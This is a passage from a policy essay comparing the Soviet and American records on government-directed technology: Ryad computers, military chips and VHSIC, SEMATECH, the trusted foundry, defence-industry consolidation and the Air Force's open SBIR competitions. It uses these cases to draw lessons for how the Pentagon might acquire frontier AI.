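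Central planning explains only part of this. Bodrova and colleagues think the main reason for the early delays was that the government provided 2.8 times less money than it had promised, which they connect with its decision to develop new oil and gas fields. In March 1971, an official reported that only three of the twelve computer plants planned for the previous five years were nearing completion, and six had no funding. A market economy would also have fallen behind if it had invested so little.

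In a market economy, the Soviet computer industry would not have depended so heavily on one source of money. By the late 1960s, American chip firms had enough civilian customers to survive a large cut in government purchases. Soviet computer makers had no other source of funding when the leadership decided that oil mattered more.

Having the whole Soviet bloc follow one design was also risky. IBM made a doubtful decision of its own when it kept integrated circuits out of the System/360, but other American firms were free to use them. Ryad was essentially the Soviet bloc's entire effort in general-purpose computers.

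### Innovation from below and from above

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista looked at how the United States and the Soviet Union each came up with new kinds of weapons. His main cases were the tactical nuclear weapons of the 1950s, which were meant for the battlefield rather than for use against distant cities.

In the United States, he finds, ideas for new weapons came from below. Researchers noticed that a weapon was technically possible, won over colleagues and military officers, and promoted it more widely. They waited for events that made it look necessary, and top officials endorsed it only after that. In the Soviet Union, people lower down had little chance to start anything, and leaders usually acted after they learned of an American weapon. The thesis behind the book, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, suggests a similar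 pattern for the neutron bomb and for advanced conventional weapons.

Secrecy was part of the reason, because Soviet military research was so compartmentalised that people in one organisation often could not draw on work in another. But *How technology fuels the arms race*, a 1988 article, points out that the Soviet system had an advantage once its leaders had made up their minds, because they could concentrate resources on an American idea and mass-produce their own version.

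Alexander's history of the Soviet atomic bomb makes the contrast less sharp. In 1940, Soviet physicists published an important discovery about nuclear fission, and no American responded. The physicists concluded that the Americans must be working on something secret, and in late 1941 a small group of them urged the government to build a uranium bomb. The project stayed fairly small until the United States exploded a bomb and Stalin ordered a massive acceleration. The proposal to launch Sputnik likewise came from the rocket designer Sergei Korolev. Soviet scientists had ideas of their own, but they needed the attention of someone at the very top, and American successes helped them get it.

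Evangelista's cases are better evidence for decentralisation than for markets. Tactical nuclear weapons had no civilian customers, and many of the Americans who promoted them worked for the government. Their advantage was that they could develop an idea and look for support without first persuading the country's leader. A government could allow researchers in its own laboratories the same freedom.

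Evangelista did not think that more innovation always made the United States safer. In his account, Americans often developed a weapon and then found a threat to justify it, which helped drive the arms race. He suggested that the United States hold back on new technology in exchange for cuts in the Soviet Union's larger numbers of weapons.

### Catching up and exploring

Frey argues that central direction works well for catching up and badly at the frontier. A government that wants to adopt an existing technology knows what to build, and it can judge its factories against foreign ones. At the frontier, it has nothing to compare them with. Useful knowledge is also spread among many people who each understand a small part of the problem, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued. In Silicon Valley, engineers could move between start-ups that were running different experiments. In Zelenograd,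 the electronics centre that Nikita Khrushchev built on the edge of Moscow, officials decided what everyone would work on.

Japan matters to Frey's case because it had private firms and still ran into trouble, so private ownership was evidently not enough. Its companies worked closely with their suppliers and excelled at improving Western products. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. But the same close ties made it hard for new firms to enter, and Japan did much worse when the centre of the computer industry moved from hardware to software.

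A centralised state launched the first satellite, Sputnik, which looks like a counterexample to Frey's argument. Frey could reasonably reply that this was an engineering problem with a clear goal, even though nobody had solved it before. The engineers knew what the rocket had to do, and a test flight would show whether it worked. The rocket was also an intercontinental missile, and its design was in many ways conservative. Its engineers had built up to it through a series of larger versions of the German V-2. They lacked materials that could withstand the heat of a very large engine, so they grouped twenty smaller rocket motors together.

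That reply saves the theory but makes it less useful for prediction. If "the frontier" means a situation in which nobody knows what to build, it may be recognisable only in hindsight. Some Soviet successes are also harder to explain away. The T-62 tank had a smooth-bore gun at least 20 years before any other country used one, according to Alexander, and for decades the Soviet Union led the world in key areas of high-energy physics.

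The Ryad computers are a problem for the other half of Frey's theory, that centralised states do well at catching up. The Soviet Union had a proven design to follow and could read much of IBM's documentation, yet the CIA expected the gap to double.

A better explanation may be that the Soviet system worked when a project needed only a few organisations and had the leadership's full attention. A missile programme could get most of what it needed through one powerful ministry. The Ryad computer project needed chips, disk drives, printers, software and customers who knew how to use the machines, and the electronics ministry delivered the chips six to eight months late. Alexander saw the same difficulty spreading to weapons by 1982, because a ministry could no longer develop a modern weapon largely by itself. In 1986, however, the CIA still believed that the Soviet Union could "surge ahead along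 a narrow front".

Building a frontier model has something in common with both. Developers know that a larger training run usually produces a better model, and a determined state could pay for one as it could for a missile. Frey disagrees that scale is enough. He pointed out in 2025 that large language models scored only about 5 percent on a difficult reasoning test despite enormous growth in size. That figure is now out of date, but his argument that somebody still has to discover new methods is stronger. A frontier model also depends on many suppliers for chips, data centres, electricity and software, and the Soviet Union was especially bad at coordinating suppliers.

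### Why China is a different kind of rival

China has private technology firms, venture capital and customers around the world, so it does not have to coordinate everything through ministries. Frey himself writes that private and foreign-backed companies drive its most dynamic industries, and that firms without strong political connections, such as the AI developer DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative. If competition among such firms is what the Soviet Union lacked, China already has a good deal of it.

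The Communist Party can still interfere with Chinese firms. Frey describes how it increasingly steers licences, credit and contracts towards companies it trusts, which forces other firms to spend time and money on political alliances. Local officials have also chased patent targets, producing a flood of patents with little value. Soviet factories met their rouble targets in much the same way. These problems are a reason to think that China could lose some of its strengths, but they are little help in predicting when. How close Chinese models are to American ones is a separate question, and answering it requires measurements.

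Trade is another important difference. The Soviet bloc had some access to American computers. It legally owned some IBM machines, the Soviet airline bought two American computers in 1975 to handle international reservations, and IBM offered Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360s at a quarter of their original price. But Soviet computer makers lacked a large foreign market that would pay them to improve. Chinese AI firms have one, and Pham notes that their open-weight models account for a growing share of AI use worldwide.

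Copying is also easier now. Soviet engineers spent years getting IBM's software to run on different circuits, whereas an AI developer can start from an exact copy of an open-weight model. Training a better one still takes a great deal of skill, and most leading American models are not open-weight. But a country that falls behind in AI can use recent technology while it tries to catch up, which the Soviet Union could rarely do with computers.

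ITIF's *Guns and Butter* credits the Soviet threat more than markets for what the United States achieved, because the threat made Americans willing to give up some consumption to pay for new technology. Its example is Lockheed's SR-71, a spy plane that could fly at three times the speed of sound. A private company built the plane, but it had no civilian market. CSIS's *Tech-Politik* likewise treats the political will and public money of those years as a model, but warns that support for science was hard to build even then.

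China looks more like the United States of the 1960s than like the Soviet Union in that it combines public money with competing firms, an approach that worked for American chips. According to Pham, Beijing set up a one-trillion-yuan ($138 billion) fund in 2025 to invest in frontier technology over twenty years.

The Soviet record therefore gives the United States no particular reason to expect to beat China. It is also only one case, and the Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States. The CIA noted that Soviet consumption per person was comparable to that of a less developed country. This poverty, which planning probably helped cause, makes it hard to tell how much of the technological gap came directly from planning and how much from having less to spend.

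The evidence better supports two narrower conclusions. Both Ryad and Evangelista's cases suggest that a country does better when several groups can pursue different ideas without needing government approval for each one. Civilian customers also make a technology less vulnerable to a change in the government's priorities. Both are good reasons for the Pentagon to want a healthy commercial AI industry, but they apply to China's government too.

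The United States can also lose these advantages. Frey credits much of its success in software to antitrust cases that broke up AT&T and pushed IBM to sell software separately from its computers. He thinks American industry has since become more concentrated, partly because large firms lobby for rules that protect them. Many employers also use non-compete clauses, which stop engineers from leaving to start a rival company.

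## 1970s to 1990s: civilian chips overtake military ones

Civilian customers can protect a technology from changes in the government's priorities, but they also give its producers less reason to care what the government wants. The Pentagon learned this with chips. In 1960, the US government bought almost half of the semiconductors that American firms shipped. By the mid-1970s it bought about a tenth, and the chips in American weapons were falling years behind those on the open market. This is the closest precedent for frontier AI, which the military also needs but which develops at a pace set by other customers.

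### The government's share of the market

The figures below, from Slomovic, cover transistors and other devices as well as integrated circuits, so the government's share in the 1960s is lower than it was for integrated circuits alone. "Government" includes NASA and the atomic energy and intelligence agencies.

| Year | Total US semiconductor shipments | Shipments to the government | Government share |
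|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | $40 million | $15 million | 38% |
| 1960 | $542 million | $258 million | 48% |
| 1965 | $884 million | $247 million | 28% |
| 1970 | $1,337 million | $275 million | 21% |
| 1973 | $3,458 million | $201 million | 6% |
| 1977 | $4,583 million | $536 million | 12% |

The government spent about twice as much in 1977 as in 1960, little more than enough to keep up with inflation, while the whole market grew more than eightfold. The government's share of the market seems to have levelled off after 1977. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put military use at 15 percent of the integrated circuits consumed in the United States in 1986 and 7 percent of those consumed worldwide.

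When the government was a large customer, its special needs could change what everyone bought. Most early transistors were made of germanium, which worked only within a narrow range of temperatures. The armed forces needed a wider range, and Slomovic describes them as a major source of demand for silicon devices. Silicon was also better for integrated circuits, and by 1966 the industry was making more silicon devices than germanium ones.

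By the late 1970s, the Pentagon was struggling to get chip makers to design anything for it. Webre reports that the companies saw military chips as technically backward, expensive to make and unlikely to lead to commercial products, even if the profit on each chip was good. They also worried about losing engineers to defence work when their survival depended on commercial products.

### What the military needed

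Radiation from space or a nuclear explosion can disrupt an ordinary silicon chip. Manufacturers can make a chip more resistant by building the circuit on an insulating material such as sapphire, but this costs more. In *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992), the Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices identified only two uses for such chips outside government: commercial satellites and nuclear power plants. Jack Kilby, who had built the first integrated circuit, chaired the group.

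Military chips also had to work across a wide range of temperatures and pass long reliability tests. In a standard test called burn-in, manufacturers ran chips at 125°C for 160 hours, or 240 hours for the most demanding class, so that weak ones would fail before delivery. The advisers suspected that some of the required tests dealt with problems the industry had already solved.

Spare parts were an even harder problem because the armed forces kept equipment in service for so long that some of its parts were 20 to 30 years old, while a new generation of memory chips came out about every three years. New military technology took 10 to 15 years to get from a successful demonstration into the field, so a weapon could enter service with memory chips that were four generations old and possibly no longer made. The advisers cited a forecast that redesigning equipment around missing chips would cost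 more than $2.9 billion over the next two to five years.

Commercial firms had little reason to solve these problems at their own expense because chip making has very high fixed costs. In the mid-1980s, a production line for the newest memory chips cost well over $100 million. A firm that made 10 million chips on such a line would have to recover $10 of that cost on each chip, compared with $2,000 if it made only 50,000 special chips for the Pentagon. Military orders were also less predictable than commercial ones.

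The Pentagon had less say over chip designs, could not count on delivery of older parts, and paid more. An extreme case was a fast memory chip planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Webre gives its expected price as $1,200, against $20 or less for a fast commercial version. But the military chip was a prototype made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon, so some of the difference was the ordinary cost of developing something new.

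### Paying for military chips

The Pentagon's main response was the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, which began around 1980. It paid six contractors to develop two generations of chips for processing data and signals, such as those from radar. The first generation was supposed to be five times better than the best laboratory chips of the time, and the second 20 times better than the first. VHSIC also subsidised putting the new chips into weapons. Its expected cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion.

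Congress's auditing agency, GAO (1985), found that the contractors had made technical progress but had significant delays with the first generation. It attributed cost increases to the programme's growing scope. GAO also advised the Pentagon against spending another $62.2 million to subsidise the use of the chips in weapons, but the Pentagon rejected the advice.

*Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final report on its own work, describes ten successful years in which the new technology steadily reached both weapons and commercial industry. Outside assessments were more mixed. Webre agreed that VHSIC had achieved many of its goals and that military chips had become more sophisticated, but found that commercial chips had improved faster, which would mean that military chips fell further behind during a programme meant to close the gap.

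Kilby's group gave VHSIC some credit for speeding up the development of smaller circuits, including commercial ones. But according to Slomovic, firms that stayed out of the programme, or that the Pentagon dropped from it, often pursued similar chips anyway on slower schedules. VHSIC probably sped up changes the industry was already making. It also used up nearly all the Pentagon's money for silicon research, and little of that research remained when the programme ended. The advisers concluded that nobody could make special defence chips that matched the best commercial ones in quality, reliability, performance and cost. Chips that went through military qualification were often more than a generation behind.

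One of VHSIC's more useful products was VHDL, a language for describing chips. Engineers can use it to record what a chip does without tying the design to a particular manufacturing process. If the original chip goes out of production, another firm can use the description to make a replacement with current technology. VHDL could not help with old chips that nobody had described in it. It became an industry standard because commercial designers found it useful too.

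The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had some success with much smaller sums. In 1981 it set up MOSIS, a service that put several customers' designs on the same silicon wafer so they could share the cost of making it. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy 1980-2025* (2025) credits the service with cutting costs and production times. DARPA also supported a Stanford computer program that worked out the manufacturing steps for a chip, and the industry used it widely. In 1987, the agency spent about $16 million on research related to chip manufacturing, while VHSIC spent $122 million. These cheaper projects influenced commercial practice because they solved problems that civilian engineers also had.

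### Ada

In the 1970s the Pentagon's contractors wrote software in hundreds of programming languages, which made it expensive to maintain. The Pentagon tried to set a standard by commissioning a single language, Ada, to replace them, and then requiring contractors to use it.

Commercial programmers mostly chose languages other than Ada, and the Pentagon's requirement to use it did not cover software bought ready-made. Under the mid-1990s policy, set out in a Pentagon memorandum that Bassman posted online in *Use of Ada*, officials were to buy commercial software whenever it met their needs, but anything written specially for the military still had to be in Ada. As commercial software improved, the rule therefore applied to less and less of what the Pentagon used. The Pentagon dropped it in 1997. Ada survived mainly in aircraft and other systems where a software failure could kill people,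 so it met a military need without steering the wider industry.

### The 1987 warning and SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s, the Pentagon had a more basic worry that American chip makers might lose the commercial market altogether. Between 1975 and 1986, their share of world sales of chips to other companies fell from about 60 percent to 45 percent, while Japan's rose from 20 percent to 45 percent. In DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, the American share fell from nearly 100 percent to less than 5 percent.

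These figures come from *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), a report by a Defense Science Board panel of outside advisers. The panel reasoned that American forces needed superior technology to offset the Soviets' larger forces, and that this technology depended on chips. Firms learned to make the best chips by producing memory chips in enormous volumes, and only commercial customers would buy that many. If Japanese firms won those customers, the panel expected American weapons to depend on foreign technology within a decade.

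The Pentagon accounted for less than 10 percent of the world market by value and about 3 percent by quantity, which implies that it paid roughly three times the average price per device. It was far too small a customer to support an industry by itself. The board therefore wanted the Pentagon to spend about $200 million a year for five years on a manufacturing institute run by chip companies, even though much of the benefit would be commercial.

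Dependence on foreign chips was still modest in 1987. In a survey of ten Air Force space systems, only about 3 percent of semiconductor device types came from abroad. But one air-to-air missile had 16 foreign components, and losing them could have stopped production for up to 18 months.

Fourteen American firms founded SEMATECH that year. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, half the amount the board had suggested for the institute, and the member companies were to provide roughly the same. SEMATECH worked on better manufacturing equipment and methods, tested them on a pilot production line and gave its members first use of the results. Unlike VHSIC, it did not ask firms to make military chips. Webre expected some benefit to national security but warned that SEMATECH could not make defence orders profitable.

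The American industry recovered soon afterwards, though the board's fear that it would keep losing ground had been reasonable. It regained the lead in sales of chip-making equipment in 1991 and of chips in 1992, and by 1993 its share of chip sales was 15 percent higher than the government had projected in 1987, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In its 1992 report *Federal Research*, GAO could not determine how much SEMATECH had contributed to the American industry's recovery in market share. The consortium's effect is hard to separate from that of a 1986 trade agreement with Japan, which set minimum prices for memory chips. GAO expected SEMATECH to meet its goal of making advanced chips with only American equipment, but noted that this would bring the industry level with Japan rather than ahead.

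The economic study *High Tech R&D Subsidies* tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Membership might have committed firms to do more of the research that also benefits their competitors, which would justify a subsidy, or it might have let them share research and avoid duplicating work. The study found that members cut their total research spending by roughly $300 million a year, which fits the second explanation better. Avoiding duplication is useful, but firms would have had reason to do it without public money.

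Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, give policy a smaller role. They argue that a country's chip firms do well when the skills they have built up happen to suit what customers want, and that no industrial structure is best in all circumstances. In 1989, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology commission called the American industry "too fragmented" to compete with Japan's large, better-organised firms, but the American industry was ahead again within a few years.

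SEMATECH may therefore have helped keep suppliers in the United States, and it directed some research towards manufacturing. But there is little sign that it gave the Pentagon more influence over what those suppliers made.

### Buying commercial products

In the 1991 Gulf War, commercial personal computers did much of the American forces' data processing, and troops had more commercial GPS receivers than military ones. Kilby's group noted that the war's celebrated precision weapons, by contrast, relied on electronics from the 1960s and 1970s. It recommended that the Pentagon buy nearly all its silicon chips from ordinary commercial production and pay for special ones only when it had a clear need.

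Defense Secretary William Perry made a similar approach general policy in June 1994. The Pentagon then had about 31,000 military specifications and standards, according to the White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*. Perry's order, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), required officials to describe what a new product should do instead of how to make it, or to use a commercial standard if that was impractical. They could use a military specification only as a last resort, and usually needed a waiver. The order exempted naval nuclear propulsion and let officials reorder items already in inventory without a waiver.

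Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that the Pentagon expected to save close to $1 billion a year. But GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) had pointed out that the Pentagon had been trying to rely less on military specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest success. Perry also acknowledged that the problem started earlier, when officials decided what a system had to do. If they asked for something no civilian wanted, removing the specification would not create a commercial product. A later policy statement quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COTS in space* stressed that officials needed the flexibility to require military specifications where appropriate.

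The Pentagon's clearest gain from buying commercial chips was access to newer technology. Commercial chips had become at least as good as military ones for most purposes, and the Pentagon could get them without paying for a separate production line. But it had to accept commercial designs and product cycles, and it still needed another source for radiation-resistant chips and chips with secret designs.

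### The trusted foundry

A chip's design can reveal how a weapon or code machine works, and a hostile manufacturer could hide a flaw in the chip. As chip making moved to Asia, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency wanted a secure American factory that would accept small orders. In 2004 they turned to IBM, the only US-based company that could make the most advanced chips they needed. The ten-year contract was initially worth more than $600 million, according to SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016). IBM made small batches of specialised chips at plants in New York and Vermont.

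The arrangement with IBM gave the government access to advanced commercial production without building its own factory. But in 2005 a Defense Science Board panel warned that the Pentagon had no overall plan for its future chip supply. By August 2014 the Pentagon had approved 63 suppliers besides IBM. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that only 15 of them could manufacture chips and that none offered technology as advanced as IBM's. Although the Pentagon had planned for sabotage and leaks, it had not planned for losing IBM as a supplier.

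In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip-making business to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, and the transfer went through in July 2015. Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative to the services IBM had provided, and that longer-term options, including a possible government-owned factory, carried risks.

GlobalFoundries kept supplying the Pentagon with trusted chips. But Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the government still depended on one of the company's factories, which could not make circuits more advanced than the 32-nanometre generation. Commercial manufacturers had moved on to smaller circuits by then. The Pentagon hoped to develop ways to use any commercial factory safely by 2019.

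The Pentagon's long contract gave it priority at IBM's factories, but the contract was probably too small to affect IBM's decision to leave chipmaking. It was worth about $60 million a year, while an advanced chip factory could cost several billion dollars to build and billions more a year to run.

### How AI compares

Frontier AI developers, like the chip makers of the 1980s, earn most of their money from civilian customers and replace their products quickly. If the Pentagon paid for a separate military model built from scratch, it would risk repeating VHSIC, with a model that was out of date by the time users received it. The Pentagon would probably have more influence by paying for things that developers and their other customers also want, as DARPA did with chip-design tools. An AI developer could also stop serving the military for purely commercial reasons, as IBM did.

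Unlike a chipmaker, an AI developer can supply a single classified network without running a separate production line, because copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Adapting and testing the model for the military's special requirements still costs money, but it may be much cheaper than making a special chip. The Pentagon can also keep an old model running without spare parts from the original manufacturer, as long as it has the weights, suitable computers and permission to use them.

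Permission for military use was much less of an issue with chips than with AI models, to which developers can attach usage policies. IBM could sell its factories, but once it had delivered a chip, it had little say over which weapon the Pentagon put it in. The kind of performance specification Perry wanted is also harder to write for a model. An engineer can test whether a chip works at 125°C, but no comparable test can establish how a model will respond to every request.

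## 1993 to 2021: fewer defence contractors and an opening to technology firms

In the autumn of 1993, about two dozen executives from the largest American defence contractors went to dinner at the Pentagon without knowing why. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, asked the defence secretary, Les Aspin, what the dinner was for. In WBUR's *The last supper* (2023), Augustine recalls Aspin replying that he would find out in about 15 minutes and probably wouldn't like it.

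After the meal, Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed the executives a graph. The Cold War was over, and the defence budget could no longer support so many companies. Perry predicted that some firms would go out of business and encouraged them to merge. The Pentagon would not arrange the mergers, but it would reimburse some of the restructuring costs. Critics called these reimbursements "payoffs for layoffs". Augustine named the dinner the Last Supper, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), accounts of how the Pentagon lost its spirit of innovation often begin with it. The following year, Perry cut back the Pentagon's military specifications.

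### A handful of prime contractors

Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments. By the Pentagon's count, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015. Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022) names the five as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Over about three decades, the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to 3, fixed-wing aircraft suppliers from 8 to 3 and satellite suppliers from 8 to 4, according to Pentagon figures quoted in Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022).

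Even after the biggest mergers, the top five firms received only 31 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending in 2000, up from 22 percent in 1990. Thousands of other firms still sold to the military, but companies that could lead the development of a new missile or fighter had become scarce.

*The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) argues that the 1993 dinner is blamed too much for the defence industry's consolidation. A 1989 study estimated that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors had already fallen from about 118,000 in 1982 to 38,000 in 1987. In 1992, a senior Pentagon official told executives that mergers were inevitable. Mullins also cites research by the economist Nayantara Hensel, who found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed Pentagon spending.

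This is good evidence that the industry would have shrunk anyway, but weaker evidence that it had to shrink to five firms. The government could block mergers, as it did in 1998 with one between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up consolidation and helped some mergers avoid antitrust challenges that were warranted.

Many contractors had also lost their civilian customers by then. In the 1950s, companies such as Ford, General Motors and General Electric ran defence divisions alongside much larger commercial businesses. In the early 1980s, defence spending rose quickly while recession and foreign competition reduced commercial orders. The military's share of American aircraft production rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985, and by then 93 percent of the work in American shipyards was military. Shipyards in the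 early 1990s had almost no other customers to turn to when the Pentagon bought less, whereas chip makers had shifted towards commercial customers and were hardly affected.

The government was also giving up its own factories. Between 1990 and 2001, government ammunition facilities fell in number from 28 to 13, and contractor-run ones from 163 to 69. The Pentagon therefore had fewer public plants to turn to if a private supplier failed to deliver.

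### What the mergers did to competition and costs

The effect of consolidation is hard to measure by comparing markets with few suppliers to markets with many. A firm that finds a much better way to make something may win most of the contracts, and officials may then stop asking for other bids because they know who will win. Concentration and weak competition would then occur together without either causing the other.

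Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, avoided this problem by using the four big mergers. Each merger involved whole companies but changed some product markets much more than others. The economists sorted 4.3 million Pentagon contract records from 1985 to 2001 into 97 categories of goods and services, then calculated how much each merger should have increased concentration in each category.

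They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every firm's squared market share. If two firms that each hold 10 percent of the market merge, their contribution to the index rises from 0.02 (0.1² + 0.1²) to 0.04 (0.2²).

Lockheed's merger with Martin Marietta, for example, should have made almost no difference to concentration in the market for weapons such as guns, where Martin Marietta had about 21 percent and Lockheed only 0.02 percent. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22 percent and Martin Marietta about 5 percent, so the merger should have raised the concentration index by 0.02. In the year after the merger, the index rose by about 0.04 in missiles and 0.006 in weapons. Carril and Duggan could then check whether the Pentagon's contracts changed more in markets like missiles than in markets like weapons.

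Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger between two firms, each with 10 percent of the market, raised the share of spending awarded without competition or after only one bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. Their standard error is consistent with an increase of about 2 to 12 points. They estimate that the same merger raised the share of spending on cost-plus contracts, which leave the government with most of the risk of an overrun, by about 5 points from an average of 15 percent, with a range of roughly 1 to 10.

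Companies might have merged because they expected competition to weaken in their markets anyway. Carril and Duggan tested this using the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the government blocked. They found no similar rise in uncompetitive contracts in markets where both companies had large shares.

Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers also raised costs. Spending fell slightly in the markets that the mergers affected most, compared with other markets, and officials had to modify contracts less often. The economists also looked at 194 major weapons programmes. After a merger, programmes run by the merged firms cost only 1 to 2 percent more than expected from the trend at other contractors.

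That last estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 13 percent. The contract records also lacked quantities and any direct measure of quality, so a contractor could have kept its price down by doing less testing without the records showing it. The study suggests that a very large increase in costs is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter to taxpayers.

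It is also uncertain whether moving to cost-plus contracts was harmful. Mullins points out that in the 1960s the Pentagon favoured fixed-price contracts to control costs, and firms responded by bidding too low and then spending more than they had bid. When nobody knows what a new weapon will cost, a fixed price may only delay the dispute over cost.

Carril and Duggan think costs stayed down mainly because of the government's power as a buyer. Lockheed Martin made about 70 percent of its sales to the US government, and a contractor that overcharged on one programme could lose the next. They could not test this explanation directly, and the mergers may also have saved money. But if they are right, the Pentagon was relying on its suppliers' dependence to make up for some of the lost competition. It cannot count on the same protection with a frontier AI developer, which sells mostly to civilians.

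### New suppliers and the Defense Innovation Unit

Even if costs stayed under control, the Pentagon had reason to worry about the quality of what it bought. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) traced the leading contractors back through their acquisitions and found that 225 companies in 1976 had combined into six by 2019, while their combined share of Pentagon contract spending stayed at around 35 percent.

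Their patents became less influential over the same period. In 1976, inventors outside this group cited its patents 17 percent more often than the average patent from the same field and year, but by 2019 they cited them 60 percent less often. Patents are a rough guide to military technology because much of it is secret, and the decline was too gradual to blame on the mergers of the 1990s. Still, the decline is consistent with the Pentagon's complaint that the most useful new technology was coming from companies that did not sell to it.

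In 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Defense Innovation Unit, with an office in Silicon Valley, to bring in such companies. Carter said the department needed the creativity of start-ups because they were at the leading edge of commercial innovation. The Army, Navy and Air Force soon created similar organisations, including the Air Force's AFWERX.

The people who ran these organisations wanted to change who chose what to build. Officials normally wrote a requirement, which then determined what was funded. Doug Beck, a later director of the Defense Innovation Unit, compared this to the saying, usually credited to Henry Ford, that customers would have asked for faster horses if asked what they wanted.

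It is difficult to tell how well the Defense Innovation Unit worked. Public contract data do not separate its spending from the rest of the Pentagon's, and most of the new organisations' contracts went to small businesses, partly because the organisations used a programme reserved for such firms. An Air Force reform within that programme gives much better evidence on whether firms should set the direction.

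### The Air Force tries open competitions

The Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small firms to develop new technology for government agencies. Until May 2018, the Air Force ran only "Conventional" competitions, which asked for very specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint used as a conductive coating on advanced aircraft. It then added "Open" competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the service might need.

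An Open award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, while a Conventional award was worth about $150,000 and lasted nine months. At the end of an Open project, the firm reported on whether its product could be useful to the Air Force. Ideally, it also had an Air Force unit that wanted to buy the product.

In a 2025 paper in the Journal of Political Economy, Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won an Air Force award with firms that narrowly lost. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, since the winners probably had better technology to begin with. Three evaluators independently scored every proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force then ranked the proposals and funded as many as its budget allowed. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were likely to be very similar, so a large difference in their later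 outcomes probably came from the award. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Of these, 1,227 entered Conventional competitions and 1,056 entered Open ones. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

| What happened after the award | Average for all applicants | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
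|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the small-business programme | 16.6% | +11.4 points | −8.6 points |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | +11.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | −8.7 points |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | +7.0 points | −1.4 points |
| At least two further small-business awards | 3.1% | −0.7 points | +9.3 points |

An Open award made a firm much more likely to win an ordinary Pentagon contract, raise venture capital and obtain a patent. A Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though it was worth three times as much. The negative estimates are too uncertain to show that Conventional awards did harm, though there is weak evidence that they made firms less likely to obtain a patent.

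Conventional winners were more likely to go on to win more small-business awards. Howell and colleagues call this lock-in, by which they mean that firms come to depend on the programme, not that the Air Force would find them expensive to replace. Officials had worried for years about "SBIR mills", companies that won many awards but produced little that the military used.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The gap between Open and Conventional awards in later Pentagon contracts was 20 points, but the standard error implies a range of about 1 to 39. The data covered only six Open competitions, compared with 328 Conventional ones. When the researchers compared only the two firms on either side of each cutoff, using a test designed for small samples, the difference in contracts was borderline, but the difference in venture capital was still clear. A broader analysis of 21,365 proposals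 going back to 2003 found a smaller but more precisely estimated gap in contracts of 9.4 points.

The later contract also did not have to be for the technology the Air Force had funded. It therefore shows only that the firm became a Pentagon supplier, although the researchers treat it as a sign that the military adopted the firm's technology. One of the researchers, Jason Rathje, also worked for the Air Force, but they have published the code behind their results.

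### Was it the rules or the firms?

Applicants to the open competitions were more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley and to have raised venture capital before than firms answering the Air Force's specific requests. Perhaps the Air Force could have kept those requests and only needed to persuade better firms to apply.

The results barely changed when Howell and colleagues accounted for each firm's age, size and type of technology. Among the 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one, an Open award still raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 16 percentage points. Winning a Conventional competition also increased a firm's patenting more when the competition was vaguer. For venture capital, however, the type of firm seems to have mattered more.

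The most likely explanation is that the firms knew about useful products that the Air Force was unaware of. With a small award, a firm had time to find a military customer and could then show investors that a very large buyer was interested.

The best-known example is Anduril, a defence technology company founded in 2017. Its first government contract was an Open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts. In 2024, the Air Force picked it as one of two firms to build a new drone aircraft, ahead of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Anduril had wealthy investors from the start and might have succeeded without the award, so comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost gives much better evidence.

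In 2022, Congress required every part of the Pentagon with a small-business research programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

### Why frontier AI may be different

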